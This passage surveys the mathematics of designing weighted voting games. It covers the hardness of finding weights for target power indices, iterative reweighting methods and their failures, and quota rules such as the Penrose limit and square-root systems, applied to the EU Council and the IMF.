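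For example, let a = (1, 1) and y = 1/4. When the list (0.75, 1) replaces a, |a·x| is 1.75 or 0.25 with equal probability, so the average is 1. For (1.25, 1), it is 2.25 or 0.25, and the average is 1.25. For (2, 2), it is 4 or 0, and the average is 2. The formula gives 1 + 1.25 − 2 = 0.25, which equals 2y times the probability of a tie between two equal voters, 1/2.

The third problem involves voting power. The absolute indices of an n-voter game are the coordinates of a point in n-dimensional space. The points for all weighted games with positive weights and θ = 0, together with all weighted averages of those points, form a polytope, which is a solid with flat faces. With three voters, the polytope is a tetrahedron. Its corners are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), which represent the three dictatorships, and (1/2, 1/2, 1/2), which represents majority rule.

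Linear optimisation over the polytope means finding the largest value of a₁c₁ + … + aₙcₙ among all its points c. Because each absolute index is an average of f(x)xᵢ, every game satisfies

$$\sum_{i=1}^n a_i\,\beta'_i=\mathbf E\big[f(x)\,(a\cdot x)\big]\;\le\;\mathbf E\big[|a\cdot x|\big]=K(a).$$

The two sides are equal for the game with weights a₁, …, aₙ, because that game passes a proposal when a·x is positive and rejects it when a·x is negative. The maximum is therefore K(a), and finding it is #P-hard. In the two-voter example, the maximum for (0.75, 1) is 1, reached by making the second voter a dictator, and the maximum for (1.25, 1) is 1.25, reached by making the first voter a dictator.

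Gopalan, Nisan and Roughgarden (2015), in *Public projects, Boolean functions and the borders of Border's theorem*, had already proved a similar result for the polytope of all possible Chow parameters. They were studying how much revenue a seller can raise for a public project such as a bridge. They also proved that it is #P-hard to decide whether any rule has a given list of Chow parameters, even if the rule may use a lottery. But their results are about whole polytopes, most of whose points are mixtures of games. The inverse problem is about single weighted games, so it could still have been easy.

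### Verification and the polynomial hierarchy

The remaining steps use the polynomial hierarchy, an infinite sequence of classes of problems with NP at the first level. The second level contains questions of the form "is there an X such that, for every Y, an easily checked condition holds?" Each further level adds another alternation between "there is" and "for every". Equivalently, a yes answer to a question at level k + 1 has a short proof that a computer can check quickly if it can get instant answers to questions at level k.

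Seinosuke Toda proved that a computer with instant answers to a #P-hard problem could solve every problem in the hierarchy in polynomial time. If a #P-hard problem belonged to some fixed level, all levels above a certain point would therefore be the same, and the hierarchy would "collapse". Most complexity theorists think this is unlikely.

The verification problem is to decide, given a game's weights, its threshold and a list c, whether c gives the game's exact absolute indices. Suppose that this problem belongs to level k. Then every point in the polytope has a short proof that it belongs there. By Carathéodory's theorem, every point in an n-dimensional polytope is a weighted average of at most n + 1 corners. The proof lists these corners and, for each, the weights of a game with those indices. The list is short enough because every weighted game can be represented by whole-number weights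 with at most about n log n binary digits each. A computer checks each game's indices and solves linear equations to find the proportions of the corners in the average.

Deciding whether a point belongs to the polytope would thus be at level k + 1. The ellipsoid algorithm can maximise a linear function over the polytope by testing whether polynomially many points belong to it. This maximisation problem, which is #P-hard, would therefore be at level k + 2.

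The final step uses a solver for the inverse problem to verify a claim that the game with weights a and threshold θ has the indices c. We divide the weights and θ by the sum of the weights, so that the weights add up to 1, and give the solver c and the new threshold. If it returns "NO", the claim is false, because otherwise the scaled weights would be a solution. If it returns some weights w, the claim is true exactly when w and a describe the same game.

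This works because two weighted games with the same threshold and the same absolute indices must be identical. The proof resembles Chow's. Let f have weights w and let g have weights v. Then

$$0=\sum_{i=1}^n (w_i-v_i)\big(\hat f(i)-\hat g(i)\big)=\mathbf E\Big[\big(|w\cdot x-\theta|+|v\cdot x-\theta|\big)\cdot|f(x)-g(x)|\Big].$$

So f and g agree on every coalition, including any that is exactly at the threshold in both games, because the proposal then passes in both. Chow's theorem also requires f̂(0) to match, but here the terms with θ cancel because both games have the same threshold.

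A common threshold also prevents dual games from being confused with each other. In [3; 2, 1, 1], a proposal fails if only A supports it, and also if only B and C do. Since these two groups together hold all the weight, the quota must be more than half of the total. In the dual game, [2; 2, 1, 1], either group can pass a proposal, so the quota is at most half.

If two games differ, one coalition that wins in the first and loses in the second proves it, and a computer can check this by adding up weights, without counting swings. The comparison therefore adds only one level. If the inverse problem were at level k, verification would be at level k + 1 and a #P-hard problem at level k + 3.

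Diakonikolas and Pavlou conclude that the inverse problem is not in the polynomial hierarchy unless the hierarchy collapses, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would make the hierarchy collapse. NP-complete problems are in the hierarchy's first level because a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. Checking a solution to the inverse problem is harder, since it can involve counting an enormous number of coalitions.

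The theorem holds for nearly all semivalues. These indices, which include the Shapley–Shubik index, give each swing a weight that depends only on how many other voters say yes. Because swings in coalitions of different sizes can count differently, the general proof starts from a partition problem in which every solution has the same two group sizes. It also adds two voters with negative weights, each equal to minus half the total of the others. It later makes these weights positive, which changes every index by a known amount.

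### Which design problems the theorem covers

The theorem applies only to exact solutions, and there are fast algorithms that come close to a target. But a method that always found the closest game and reported its distance from the target would also solve the exact problem, so finding the closest game for the absolute index and a given threshold is at least as hard.

Designers usually want normalised shares, which the proof does not cover. It relies on each absolute index being an average over coalitions, which makes sums such as a₁β′₁ + … + aₙβ′ₙ easy to handle. Normalising divides by the total number of swings, so the result is no longer such an average. Diakonikolas and Pavlou left open how hard the inverse problem is for indices that are not semivalues, such as the normalised Banzhaf index, though it would be surprising if normalising made the problem easy.

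The threshold is also part of the input, as when a treaty already fixes a body's quota. The proof uses only θ = 0, so the problem is hard even when a proposal needs just half the weight to pass. A designer who can also choose the quota faces a different problem, because any of several games with the same absolute indices would then be acceptable.

The theorem concerns the worst case as the number of voters and the number of digits in their weights grow without limit. If a designer accepts only whole-number weights below some modest limit, dynamic programming can check any proposed game quickly. This puts the restricted problem in NP, and the theorem no longer applies to it. The restricted problem may still be hard because there are many games to search, but the theorem is weak evidence about councils with a few dozen members and weights of two or three digits.

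### Changing power by removing voters

In *Control by Deleting Players from Weighted Voting Games Is NP^PP-Complete*, Kaczmarek and Rothe (2025) studied whether removing at most k other voters, without changing the quota or the remaining weights, can lower a given voter's absolute Banzhaf index.

In their example, the game is [8; 3, 3, 2, 2, 2, 1] and the voter in question has weight 2. This voter has 8 swings among the 32 coalitions of the others, so the index is 1/4. If a voter with weight 3 leaves, the index falls to 3/16. If another voter with weight 2 leaves instead, it stays at 1/4.

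The general question of whether removing some voters has a desired effect on a given voter's power has been proved complete for the class NP^PP. For problems in this class, every yes answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly if it gets instant answers to questions in PP. Here the proof is the list of voters to remove, and checking it requires comparing the voter's power before and after, which is a PP question. By Toda's theorem, NP^PP contains the entire polynomial hierarchy.

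The proof starts from the problem of deciding whether the first k variables of a logical formula can be fixed so that at most half of the settings of the other variables make the formula true. Each of the first k variables has two voters, one for "true" and one for "false", and removing one of them fixes the variable. The voter whose power is in question has weight 1, like the extra voter in the subset problem, so it has a swing only when the other members of a coalition have a total weight exactly one less than the quota. The weights make many of these swings correspond to settings that satisfy the formula.

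The same result holds if the goal is to keep the voter's power the same or to prevent it from rising. In *Control by Adding Players to Change or Maintain the Shapley-Shubik* (2024), Kaczmarek and Rothe had proved the corresponding results for adding voters. For removals, they left open the cases where the goal is to raise a voter's power or to prevent it from falling. The second case includes one of their own examples, in which Luxembourg insists that Britain's departure from the EU must not reduce Luxembourg's power. They also expect the normalised index to be harder to analyse, because a voter's share depends on everyone else's swings.

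Kaczmarek and Rothe suggest that the result gives practical protection against manipulation, because standard solvers can't handle problems in such a large class. For a real council, though, the protection is slight. A member of a 27-seat council who wants to know which two departures would reduce its power has only 325 pairs to check, and when the weights are small, dynamic programming can check each pair almost instantly.

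## Tests of methods that adjust the weights step by step

Researchers choosing weights for a large council usually look for a good game rather than the best one. They start with a guess and correct the weights in rounds, based on the power that the current weights produce. Each round only requires computing the power in a known game, which is quick when the weights are small whole numbers.

### Three update rules

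Let wᵢ be voter i's current weight, βᵢ the share of power it produces and tᵢ the target share. In the method of Laruelle and Widgrén, as de Nijs and Wilmer set it out, the new weight is

$$w_i^{\text{new}}=w_i\cdot\frac{t_i}{\beta_i}.$$

The method starts with the target shares as weights and adjusts them repeatedly until the distance between the resulting distribution of power and the target falls below a level the user chose, or until it reaches a maximum number of rounds. The quota stays fixed throughout.

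Leech adds a correction instead of multiplying:

$$w_i^{\text{new}}=w_i+\lambda\,(t_i-\beta_i).$$

Here λ is a positive step size that the user chooses. The corrections add to zero, so the total weight doesn't change. The method stops when the sum of the squared differences between target and achieved shares is small enough. Leech fixes the quota in advance.

Leech applied this rule to the IMF's Board of Governors, which had 178 members in 1999. The target gave the United States 17.55% of the power. To reach it, the method gave the United States 14.06% of the votes for decisions by simple majority and 69.78% for decisions that need 85% of the votes. A quota of 85% is close to unanimity, under which all members have equal power, so only very unequal weights can produce the intended inequality. With 69.78% of the votes, the United States can block any decision, but to pass one it needs 15.22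 of the 30.22 percentage points held by the other 177 members, just over half.

In both cases the sum of squares fell below 10⁻¹⁵, which corresponds to an error of about 2 × 10⁻⁹ per member. But the body is so large that Leech used an approximate formula for the indices, so the true errors may be bigger.

For the 15-member EU Council under the Treaty of Nice, Leech computed the indices exactly and used a square-root target. The sum of squared errors did not fall below about 10⁻⁸, which means a typical error of less than 0.003 percentage points per member. Germany's share of the votes rose from 12.24% to 15.12%, and Spain's fell from 11.39% to 9.34%. Leech kept the quota of 169 votes out of 237 and the separate requirement that supporters represent 62% of the population, so the method also works for rules that are not purely weighted.

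*Efficient Algorithm for Designing Weighted Voting Games* (Aziz, Paterson and Leech, 2007) uses whole-number weights because they allow power to be calculated quickly and exactly. The first weights come from a normal approximation. The program then plots each voter's weight against their power, fits quadratic curves through the points, and takes each voter's new weight from the curve at their target power. It multiplies all the weights by a common factor, chosen to minimise the rounding error, and rounds them. It stops when the sum of squared errors is small enough. Aziz, Paterson and Leech keep the quota at a simple majority in their examples and call it an extra degree of freedom that they ignored.

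Fitting a quadratic curve requires three points with different powers. No three-voter game has three different shares, so this method suits only larger bodies. Aziz and colleagues report an error below 10⁻⁸ for 30 voters after three rounds. But the weights they print for a 30-member EU can't be that accurate. Belgium, the Czech Republic, Hungary and Portugal all get 30 votes and therefore equal power, but their targets range from 2.93% to 3.01%. These four countries alone add at least 4 × 10⁻⁷ to the sum of squared errors. The reported error was presumably calculated from a finer set of weights.

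Their appendix logs another run, with 27 voters. The error starts at 1.2 × 10⁻⁸, rises to 8.1 × 10⁻⁸ and ends at 9.6 × 10⁻⁹. The log lists the same weights for the last two errors, so one of them must come from weights missing from the log. Since the starting weights were already very good, the run gives little evidence of how well the method works from a poor start.

### A run that fails

The multiplying rule can go wrong even with only three voters. One example has a target of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), a quota of 0.51, and weights that are rescaled to add up to 1 after each update.

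| Round | Weights | Winning coalitions | Shares of power | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500, 0.300, 0.200 | voter 1 with at least one other | 3/5, 1/5, 1/5 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.391, 0.422, 0.188 | any two voters | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.333 |
| 3 | 0.543, 0.352, 0.104 | any with voter 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 |

The first game is already the best possible for this target. But it gives voter 1 too much power and voter 2 too little, so the rule multiplies voter 1's weight by 0.5/0.6 and voter 2's by 0.3/0.2. Voter 3 has exactly the right share and keeps a weight of 0.2. The new weights, 0.417, 0.45 and 0.2, add up to 1.067, and dividing them by this total gives the second row. Voters 2 and 3 can now win together. The next update raises voter 1's weight above the quota, which leaves voters 2 and 3 with no power, so the update after that would divide by zero.

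With this quota, voter 1's weight must be between 0.49 and 0.51 to produce the best game. Above that range voter 1 wins alone, and below it the other two can win together. The first update overshoots the range by about 0.1. A quota of 0.6 widens the range to between 0.4 and 0.6, but the same calculation still makes voter 1 a dictator in the third round. The version that de Nijs and Wilmer print leaves out the rescaling. With a quota of 0.51, it returns to the best shares in the third round and divides by zero after the fourth.

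Leech's rule can't divide by zero, but it never settles on this target. With λ = 0.1, the first update moves 0.01 of the weight from voter 1 to voter 2. Voters 2 and 3 then weigh exactly 0.51 together, so any two voters can win. The next update restores the best game, and a later one destroys it again. Adding up the corrections over r rounds shows why this must go on:

$$\frac1r\sum_{s=0}^{r-1}\beta\big(w^{(s)}\big)=t-\frac{w^{(r)}-w^{(0)}}{\lambda r}.$$

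As long as the weights stay between 0 and 1, the last term shrinks to zero, so the average of the power distributions over the steps approaches the target. If no game has the target distribution, the method never settles on one game. A council could meet the target on average by using these games in turn, but the designer wanted a single rule.

### Leech's fixed-point argument

Leech (2001) proposed in *Fair Reweighting of the Votes in the EU Council of Ministers* that the EU routinely use such a method to recalculate its weights whenever a country joined, instead of negotiating them. This would require a solution to exist every time.

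The later paper argues that an exact solution exists if the body is large enough. Suppose the weights are scaled to add up to 1, and let T(w) = w + λ(t − β(w)) be the result of one update. If T(w*) = w*, the correction is zero, so w* gives exactly the target. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a continuous function from a closed, bounded, convex set into itself maps at least one point to itself. The possible lists of weights form such a set. The updated weights still add up to 1, and a small enough λ keeps each of them between 0 and 1. A solution therefore exists, provided that power varies continuously with the weights.

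For any actual number of voters, power changes in jumps as the weights vary. Leech considers it reasonable to assume that power changes continuously when the number of voters is large. The EU and IMF calculations came very close to their targets, as we would expect if the jumps were tiny near the resulting weights.

Having many voters does not by itself make power nearly continuous for all possible weights. If it did, the argument would imply that practically every target can be nearly achieved in a large body, which Alon and Edelman's theorem rules out for targets such as (3/4, 1/4, 0, …, 0). The assumption is more plausible when no voter is meant to have a large share of the power.

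Even a continuous update rule with a fixed point might never reach it. The function that turns x into 1 − x has a fixed point at 1/2, but repeating it from 0.3 gives 0.7, 0.3, 0.7 and so on. Brouwer's theorem concerns whether a solution exists, so it doesn't show that repeated updates will reach one. Leech's evidence for convergence comes from the calculations, which did converge.

Leech also suggests, by analogy with prices in an economy, that the solution is unique under simple majority, reasoning that giving one voter more weight can't increase another's power. That premise doesn't always hold. With weights of 3, 1 and 1, the first voter decides alone. If the second voter's weight rises to 3, any two voters can win together, and the third voter's chance of being decisive goes from 0 to 1/2. As Leech notes, uniqueness matters little to a designer, because any weights that produce the target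 will do.

### Trials on random targets

De Keijzer and colleagues point out that none of these methods guarantees how close it will get to the target. They add that such methods can stall when new weights describe the same game as the old ones, or get stuck at a game that is better than its neighbours but not the best. For the Shapley–Shubik index, Fatima, Wooldridge and Jennings published a similar method in 2008 with a proof that no update moves any voter's power further from its target. The Banzhaf methods have no such proof, and the three-voter run shows that updates can make the result much worse.

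De Nijs and Wilmer tested the multiplying rule on 10,000 random targets for eight voters, with every possible target equally likely. They tried 19 quotas, from 0.05 to 0.95, and ran 50 rounds each time. The best average results came at a quota of 0.65 when the run started from the target and at 0.6 for the other starting points. They had expected 0.5 to work best, because more coalitions have about half the members than any other size. A likely reason it did not is that a quota of 0.5 makes a dictator of any voter who reaches half the weight, and dictatorships end the run.

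They compared three sets of starting weights. Starting from equal weights would be pointless, since equal voters have equal power and the first update turns their weights into the target. One alternative was the centre of the region of weights listed in descending order. With eight voters, this gives the strongest voter 34% of the weight and the weakest 1.6%, whatever the target. The other was halfway between the target and equal weights. The results below are for a quota of 0.6.

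| Starting weights | Average distance after 50 rounds | Worst distance |
|---|---|---|
| The target | 0.118 | 0.799 |
| Centre of the ordered weights | 0.080 | 0.605 |
| Halfway between the target and equal weights | 0.083 | 0.423 |

Starting from the target was clearly the worst choice, even though it usually gives the closest first game. About one target in five produced a null voter immediately, which ended the run before the first update. After five rounds more than 40% of the runs had produced a null voter, and after 100 rounds more than 80% had, wherever they started. The average improvement was significant only in the first four rounds. De Nijs and Wilmer conclude that the method generally doesn't converge to the target.

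These failure rates apply to uniformly random targets with eight voters. Such targets often include a voter with a very small share, who easily becomes a null voter. A council with more members and a more even target should have this problem less often.

### Three repairs

De Nijs and Wilmer also tried three ways of dealing with null voters. The first restarts the run halfway between the best weights so far and equal weights. The second requires a minimum number of supporters as well as the quota, which gives light voters some power. The EEC's requirement of four supporters had the same effect for Luxembourg. This repair changes the voting rule, so the result may no longer be a weighted voting game. The third adds a constant s to both shares in the update:

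$$w_i^{\text{new}}=w_i\cdot\frac{t_i+s}{\beta_i+s}.$$

The denominator can no longer be zero, and the corrections are smaller. With s = 0.4, for example, a voter with a target of 0.3 and a share of 0.2 has its weight multiplied by 1.17 instead of 1.5.

They tested each version on 5,000 new targets for eight voters, using the settings that had worked best for that version. All runs started from the centre of the ordered weights and lasted 50 rounds. The quota was 0.5 for the version with the added constant and 0.6 for the others.

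| Version | Average distance from target | Average gap to best known game | Better than original | Worse than original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0801 | 0.0520 | | |
| At least three supporters | 0.0761 | 0.0481 | 23.6% | 18.6% |
| Restart | 0.0643 | 0.0363 | 32.9% | 0% |
| Added constant, s = 0.4 | 0.0357 | 0.0078 | 86.2% | 12.0% |

The added constant is easily the best repair on average and adds almost no computation, but some updates still lead to a worse game. In the three-voter example with a quota of 0.51 and s = 0.4, the run still goes from the best game to one that gives each voter a third of the power, and then to a dictatorship. The run can continue from the dictatorship, but the next game gives voter 2 three fifths of the power. A user should therefore store the best game found instead of taking the last one.

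The third column compares each result with the closest distribution in a database of 1,094,138 distributions from earlier runs. The database contains at most 80% of the eight-voter distributions in Kurz's complete list, so the true gap between each result and the best game could be larger than the table shows.

De Nijs and Wilmer call the remaining error insignificant because the repaired method's average distance, 0.0357, is less than a tenth of 14/37, the distance that Kurz conjectured for the hardest target. This standard is lenient because it compares an average with the hardest case. By their figures, the best known games were at an average distance of about 0.028, so the repaired method's average was still more than a quarter larger.

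### Larger bodies and when to stop

Kurz and Napel later ran step-by-step searches on 10,000 random targets for each number of voters from 8 to 20. The targets came from a grid with steps of 0.01. They used the results to estimate how close weighted games can get to the targets.

| Voters | Median distance | Average distance | Distance reached for only 1% of targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0226 | 0.0248 | 0.0108 |
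| 10 | 0.0097 | 0.0107 | 0.0046 |
| 12 | 0.0041 | 0.0045 | 0.0019 |
| 15 | 0.0011 | 0.0012 | 0.0006 |
| 18 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 0.0003 |
| 20 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 0.0003 |

The searches took about 5 seconds per target with eight voters (14 hours in total) and about 11 seconds per target with 20 voters (31 hours in total). A median distance of 0.001 in a 15-member body is smaller than most purposes require.

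For up to seven voters, Kurz and Napel found the best game for every target on the grid. At eight, they switched to random samples, which may contain relatively few hard targets. The average distance fell by 54% from seven voters to eight, compared with 31% from six to seven.

Each of these distances is achievable, since it can be checked by computing the power in the game that the search found, but a closer game may exist. The median distance stops improving at about 18 voters, although the number of possible games keeps growing enormously, probably because the search misses closer games. Kurz and Napel's integer program came far closer to the square-root target for the 25-member EU Council. Proving that a game is the best still requires a complete list of games or an exact optimisation.

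Kurz and Napel suggest using the table to decide when to stop searching. With 11 voters the median distance is 0.0064, so if the current game is further than that from the target, they put the odds of finding a better one at 50:50. If it is closer than 0.0031, a distance reached for only 1% of the targets, they put the odds at about 1 to 99. These odds don't follow from the table. A designer who has found a game at 0.0031 already knows that the target is one of the few that allow such a small distance, and the table doesn't show how often those targets have an even closer game. The table does show whether a result is unusually poor for a body of that size, and a poor result is a good reason to try again from different starting weights.

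## Tests of using the target as weights

Step-by-step methods usually end with weights that differ from the target, as Leech's did for the IMF. A simpler method uses the target shares as weights and chooses only the quota. With the right quota, each member's share of the votes is also its share of the power, so a government can read its influence from the treaty.

### The Penrose limit theorem

In many large bodies, a quota of one half makes power nearly proportional to weight. Penrose suggested this in 1952 without a rigorous proof. Lindner (2008) gives a modern statement in *A special case of Penrose's limit theorem when abstention is allowed*. Under certain conditions, the ratio between any two voters' powers approaches the ratio between their weights as the number of voters grows without limit and the quota stays at half the total weight.

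Lindner's example is the US Electoral College, with each state and the District of Columbia as a single voter. After the 2000 census there were 538 votes and the quota was 270. California had 10.2% of the votes and 11.4% of the power, while a state with three votes had 0.558% of the votes and 0.546% of the power. The absolute differences for all 51 voters add up to 2.6 percentage points, and California accounts for nearly half of that.

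Lindner and Owen (2007), in *Cases where the Penrose limit theorem does not hold*, give counterexamples in which the theorem fails even though the quota is one half and each weight shrinks towards zero as a share of the total. Penrose's argument implies that these conditions are sufficient. Lindner and Owen call the theorem "really a conjecture".

Using the target as weights can fail even in a large body. Suppose one voter has weight 1, all the others have weight 2, and a proposal needs more than half the total weight to pass. With 100 heavy voters, the total is 201, so 50 heavy voters fall short with 100 but win with 101 if the light voter joins them. Any 51 voters can then pass a proposal, so the light voter has as much power as anyone else. With 101 heavy voters, the total is 203. Fifty heavy voters and the light one now lose with 101, while any 51 heavy voters win on their own, so the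 light voter has no power. As heavy voters are added one at a time, the ratio of the light voter's power to a heavy voter's alternates between 1 and 0, although the ratio of their weights is always 1/2. Luxembourg was powerless in 1958 for the same reason.

The theorem also fails when one voter keeps a fixed share of the weight. In *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system*, Petróczy (2026) gives one voter 20% of the weight, splits the rest equally among small voters and sets the quota at 50%. As the number of small voters grows, their random votes tend to split more evenly, and the large voter's share of the power rises from 48% with 50 small voters to 74% with 100 and 98% with 200.

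Mathematicians have proved Penrose's limit theorem for the Banzhaf index and a quota of one half under stricter conditions, which Lindner thinks could probably be relaxed. Another conjecture is that the theorem holds with probability 1 for large classes of games. Chang, Chua and Machover (2006) tested this conjecture with simulations in *L S Penrose's limit theorem*. Lindner considers the counterexamples contrived and expects power to follow weight in most large bodies where the largest weight isn't many times the smallest.

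### Moving the quota

Most councils are too small for a limit theorem to be reliable, but a different quota can help. Słomczyński and Życzkowski (2007), in *From a toy model to the double square root voting system*, studied bodies with one large voter and many equal small ones. If one voter has two votes and eight others have one each, the large voter has 20% of the votes and should have 20% of the power.

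| Quota (out of 10 votes) | Swings, large voter | Swings, each small voter | Large voter's share of power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or 6 | 126 | 56 | 0.220 |
| 7 | 84 | 42 | 0.200 |
| 8 | 36 | 22 | 0.170 |
| 9 | 9 | 7 | 0.138 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 0.111 |

With a quota near half the total weight, the large voter has too much power. If the quota requires unanimity, all voters have equal power. With a quota of 7, the large voter has exactly twice as many swings as each small voter, so power is proportional to weight.

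For weights that add up to 1, Słomczyński and Życzkowski's general formula for the quota is

$$q^*=\frac12\left(1+\sqrt{w_1^2+w_2^2+\dots+w_n^2}\right).$$

In the nine-voter example, the squares add up to 0.12 and q* is 0.673, so a proposal needs 7 of the 10 votes.

The formula comes from the weight of a random coalition. If every voter flips a coin, voter i contributes either wᵢ or nothing. The total weight of the yes votes therefore has mean 1/2 and variance

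$$\sigma^2=\tfrac14\big(w_1^2+w_2^2+\dots+w_n^2\big).$$

With many voters and no very heavy ones, the total weight of the yes votes roughly follows a normal distribution. Voter i has a swing when the other yes votes weigh at least q − wᵢ but less than q. The probability of a swing is the area under the normal curve for the others' total over this interval, which has width wᵢ. The interval's midpoint is q − wᵢ/2 and the others' total averages (1 − wᵢ)/2, so the midpoint is q − 1/2 above the average for every voter. If the curve had the same height at that point for every voter, and if the area were width times height, power would be exactly proportional to weight.

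This approximation has two errors. The curve bends within the interval, so its height at the midpoint differs slightly from its average height. Leaving out voter i also reduces the variance by wᵢ²/4, which changes the shape of the curve a little. Both errors are larger for heavier voters and roughly proportional to the curve's second derivative, which measures how sharply it bends. Their combined effect gives heavy voters too much power near the centre, where the curve bends downwards, as with California, and too little far out in the tail, where it bends upwards.

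In between is the inflection point, where the curve is almost a straight line and both errors nearly vanish. On a bell curve this point is one standard deviation above the mean, at 1/2 + σ, which is q*. There the absolute index is approximately

$$\beta'_i\approx\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi e}}\;\frac{w_i}{\sqrt{w_1^2+\dots+w_n^2}}.$$

Słomczyński and Życzkowski point out that the higher quota makes each voter's chance of being decisive about 39% lower than with a quota of one half. The share of coalitions that win also falls from about half to about 16%, because about 16% of a bell curve lies more than one standard deviation above the mean. The share of winning coalitions doesn't keep falling as the body grows.

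### When one weight dominates

The derivation requires the largest weight to be much smaller than the square root of the sum of squared weights. For square-root weights, this means each country's population must be small compared with the total. If this condition fails, the quota can be badly wrong.

For the target (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), for example, q* is 0.81. The two heaviest voters have a combined weight of only 0.8, so all three voters must agree and each has a third of the power. The distance from the target is 0.33. A quota of 0.5 would have given the three-voter game closest to the target, at a distance of 0.2.

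A larger body doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Suppose one voter should have 40% of the power and 19 others should share the rest equally. With the target as weights, a 50% quota gives the large voter 94% of the power. The formula's quota, q*, is 71%, which gives the large voter only 22%. A quota of about 63% would come close to the target, giving it 42%.

The formula works well for the square-root weights of the EU Council, where no country is so dominant. Słomczyński and Życzkowski also searched numerically for the quota with the smallest root-mean-square difference between power and weight. For 15 members, the search gave 64.4% and the formula 64.9%; for 25, 62.0% and 62.2%; and for 27, 61.5% and 61.6%. The method works only for the Banzhaf index, because the Shapley–Shubik index has no such minimum.

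### A quota that depends only on the number of members

Since q* depends on the weights, it would have to change whenever populations did. Życzkowski and Słomczyński (2011), in *Square root voting system, optimal threshold and π*, therefore worked out an average quota for square-root weights. If xᵢ is country i's share of the total population, the formula becomes

$$q^*=\frac12\left(1+\frac{1}{\sqrt{x_1}+\dots+\sqrt{x_n}}\right).$$

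They treat every possible distribution of population among n countries as equally likely. The average of √xᵢ is then about √π/(2√n), so the n square roots add up to about √(πn)/2. Putting this into the formula gives

$$\bar q=\frac12+\frac{1}{\sqrt{\pi n}}.$$

For 27 members, q̄ is 60.86%, while the formula for q* gives 61.58% with the EU's 2010 populations. If all 27 countries had the same population, q* would be 59.62%, its lowest possible value.

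### Three quotas compared on the EU Council

Kurz and Napel used the square-root targets for the EU Council and its predecessors as weights, and tested quotas of 50%, q* and q̄. They compared each result with the target and with the best game they could find. The table gives the sum of absolute differences from the target.

| Year | Members | 50% quota | q* | q̄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | 6 | 0.300 | 0.091 | 0.091 |
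| 1973 | 9 | 0.066 | 0.060 | 0.070 |
| 1981 | 10 | 0.039 | 0.033 | 0.026 |
| 1986 | 12 | 0.029 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 1995 | 15 | 0.027 | 0.007 | 0.006 |
| 2006 | 25 | 0.019 | 0.0007 | 0.0031 |
| 2011 | 27 | 0.018 | 0.0006 | 0.0025 |

The choice of quota matters most in the smallest and largest bodies. Using q* removes more than two thirds of the error for the six founders and reduces it by a factor of 28 for 27 members. For nine members, q* hardly helps, and q̄ is slightly worse than a simple majority.

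The overall pattern is similar under Kurz and Napel's other two measures, the largest deviation and the population-weighted total, but the ranking of the three quotas changes for nine members. With nine members, the averaged quota is the worst by the largest deviation and the best by the weighted total. With 27 members, q* brings every country within 0.016 percentage points of its target, while a 50% quota leaves one country 0.34 points off.

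As the EU grows from 15 to 25 members, the error at q* falls by a factor of nine, but the error at q̄ only halves. Kurz and Napel suspect that the normal approximation becomes much more accurate for the enlarged EU. Only q* benefits fully from this, because q̄ does not depend on the actual populations.

The results look much worse when compared with the best known games. For six members, the distance at q* is 76% greater than the smallest possible. For 15 members it is about 14 times that of the best known game, and for 27 more than a thousand times. Kurz and Napel conclude that designers may have good reason to optimise each case separately, even for large bodies.

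For the 27-member council, though, the remaining error has little practical importance. Kurz and Napel calculate that moving 50,000 people from Germany to France would shift the square-root target by 0.00006. The error at q* is ten times as large, comparable to the effect of miscounting half a million people in a union of about 500 million. More accuracy than that is useful only if the census and the coin-toss model of voting are both equally accurate.

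Square-root weights and the quotas q* and q̄ are usually irrational, and Kurz and Napel cite work showing that rounding them to four decimal places can produce a significantly different game. A designer should therefore recalculate the power from the rounded figures that will go into the treaty.

### Other targets

Square-root targets for the EU suit this method because they spread power widely. To test it more generally, Kurz and Napel applied the three quotas to every target on their grid, for up to 20 voters. The grid has 97 million targets at 20 voters. The table compares the median distances with those of the best games they found. For eight or more voters, the medians for the best games come from samples of the grid.

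| Voters | 50% quota | q* | q̄ | Best game found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.560 | 0.400 | 0.320 | 0.240 |
| 5 | 0.347 | 0.280 | 0.250 | 0.101 |
| 7 | 0.247 | 0.189 | 0.159 | 0.042 |
| 10 | 0.153 | 0.114 | 0.079 | 0.010 |
| 15 | 0.097 | 0.061 | 0.042 | 0.001 |
| 20 | 0.078 | 0.044 | 0.038 | 0.0005 |

For three or more voters, both formulas clearly do better than a 50% quota across the grid, though not for every target. But the median error at q* with 20 voters is about 70 times the error for the 27-member EU. The method also does worse relative to the best game as the number of voters grows. The median distance at q* is less than twice the median for the best game with three voters, but more than 50 times as large with 15.

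The median error is smaller at q̄ than at q*, even though q* takes the weights into account, probably because many targets on the grid give one voter a large share. In the earlier example with a 40% voter, q* overcorrected, while a quota of 63%, which is q̄ for 20 voters, worked well. For targets that suit the method, q* is better. With 20 voters, the error is at most 0.006 for a tenth of all targets at q*, compared with 0.010 at q̄.

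### A target that no quota can fix

Having no dominant voter is still not always enough. Kurz and Napel return to the target in which all voters have equal power except the last, who has half as much. Using this target as weights gives the last voter weight 1 and everyone else weight 2. Whatever the quota, the last voter has either the same power as the others or none. The distance from the target is about 1/n in both cases. Each of the three quota rules leaves the last voter powerless for infinitely many n.

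Compared with using the target as the weights, Kurz and Napel's weighted games halve the total distance in large bodies and reduce the largest single deviation from about 1/(2n) to about 1/n². With 20 voters, for instance, 12 voters can have weight 3, seven can have weight 2 and the last can have weight 1, with a quota of 4. The last voter then has 12 swings and the others have 24 or 26. The largest deviation is 0.0025, a tenth of the deviation with the target weights.

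Few councils would want this rule, because almost any two members could pass a proposal. Its dual gives the same power but lets almost any two members block a proposal. The example proves that the relative error of the simple method need not disappear in large bodies, but the total error shrinks towards zero. The relative error matters mainly to the last voter, who may end up with no power.

### Adjusting the threshold at the IMF

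Petróczy tested the same idea on the IMF's Board of Governors, which now has 191 members. The study leaves the voting weights alone, because they depend on financial contributions and are hard to renegotiate, and changes only the decision threshold. (At the IMF, "quota" means a member's financial contribution.)

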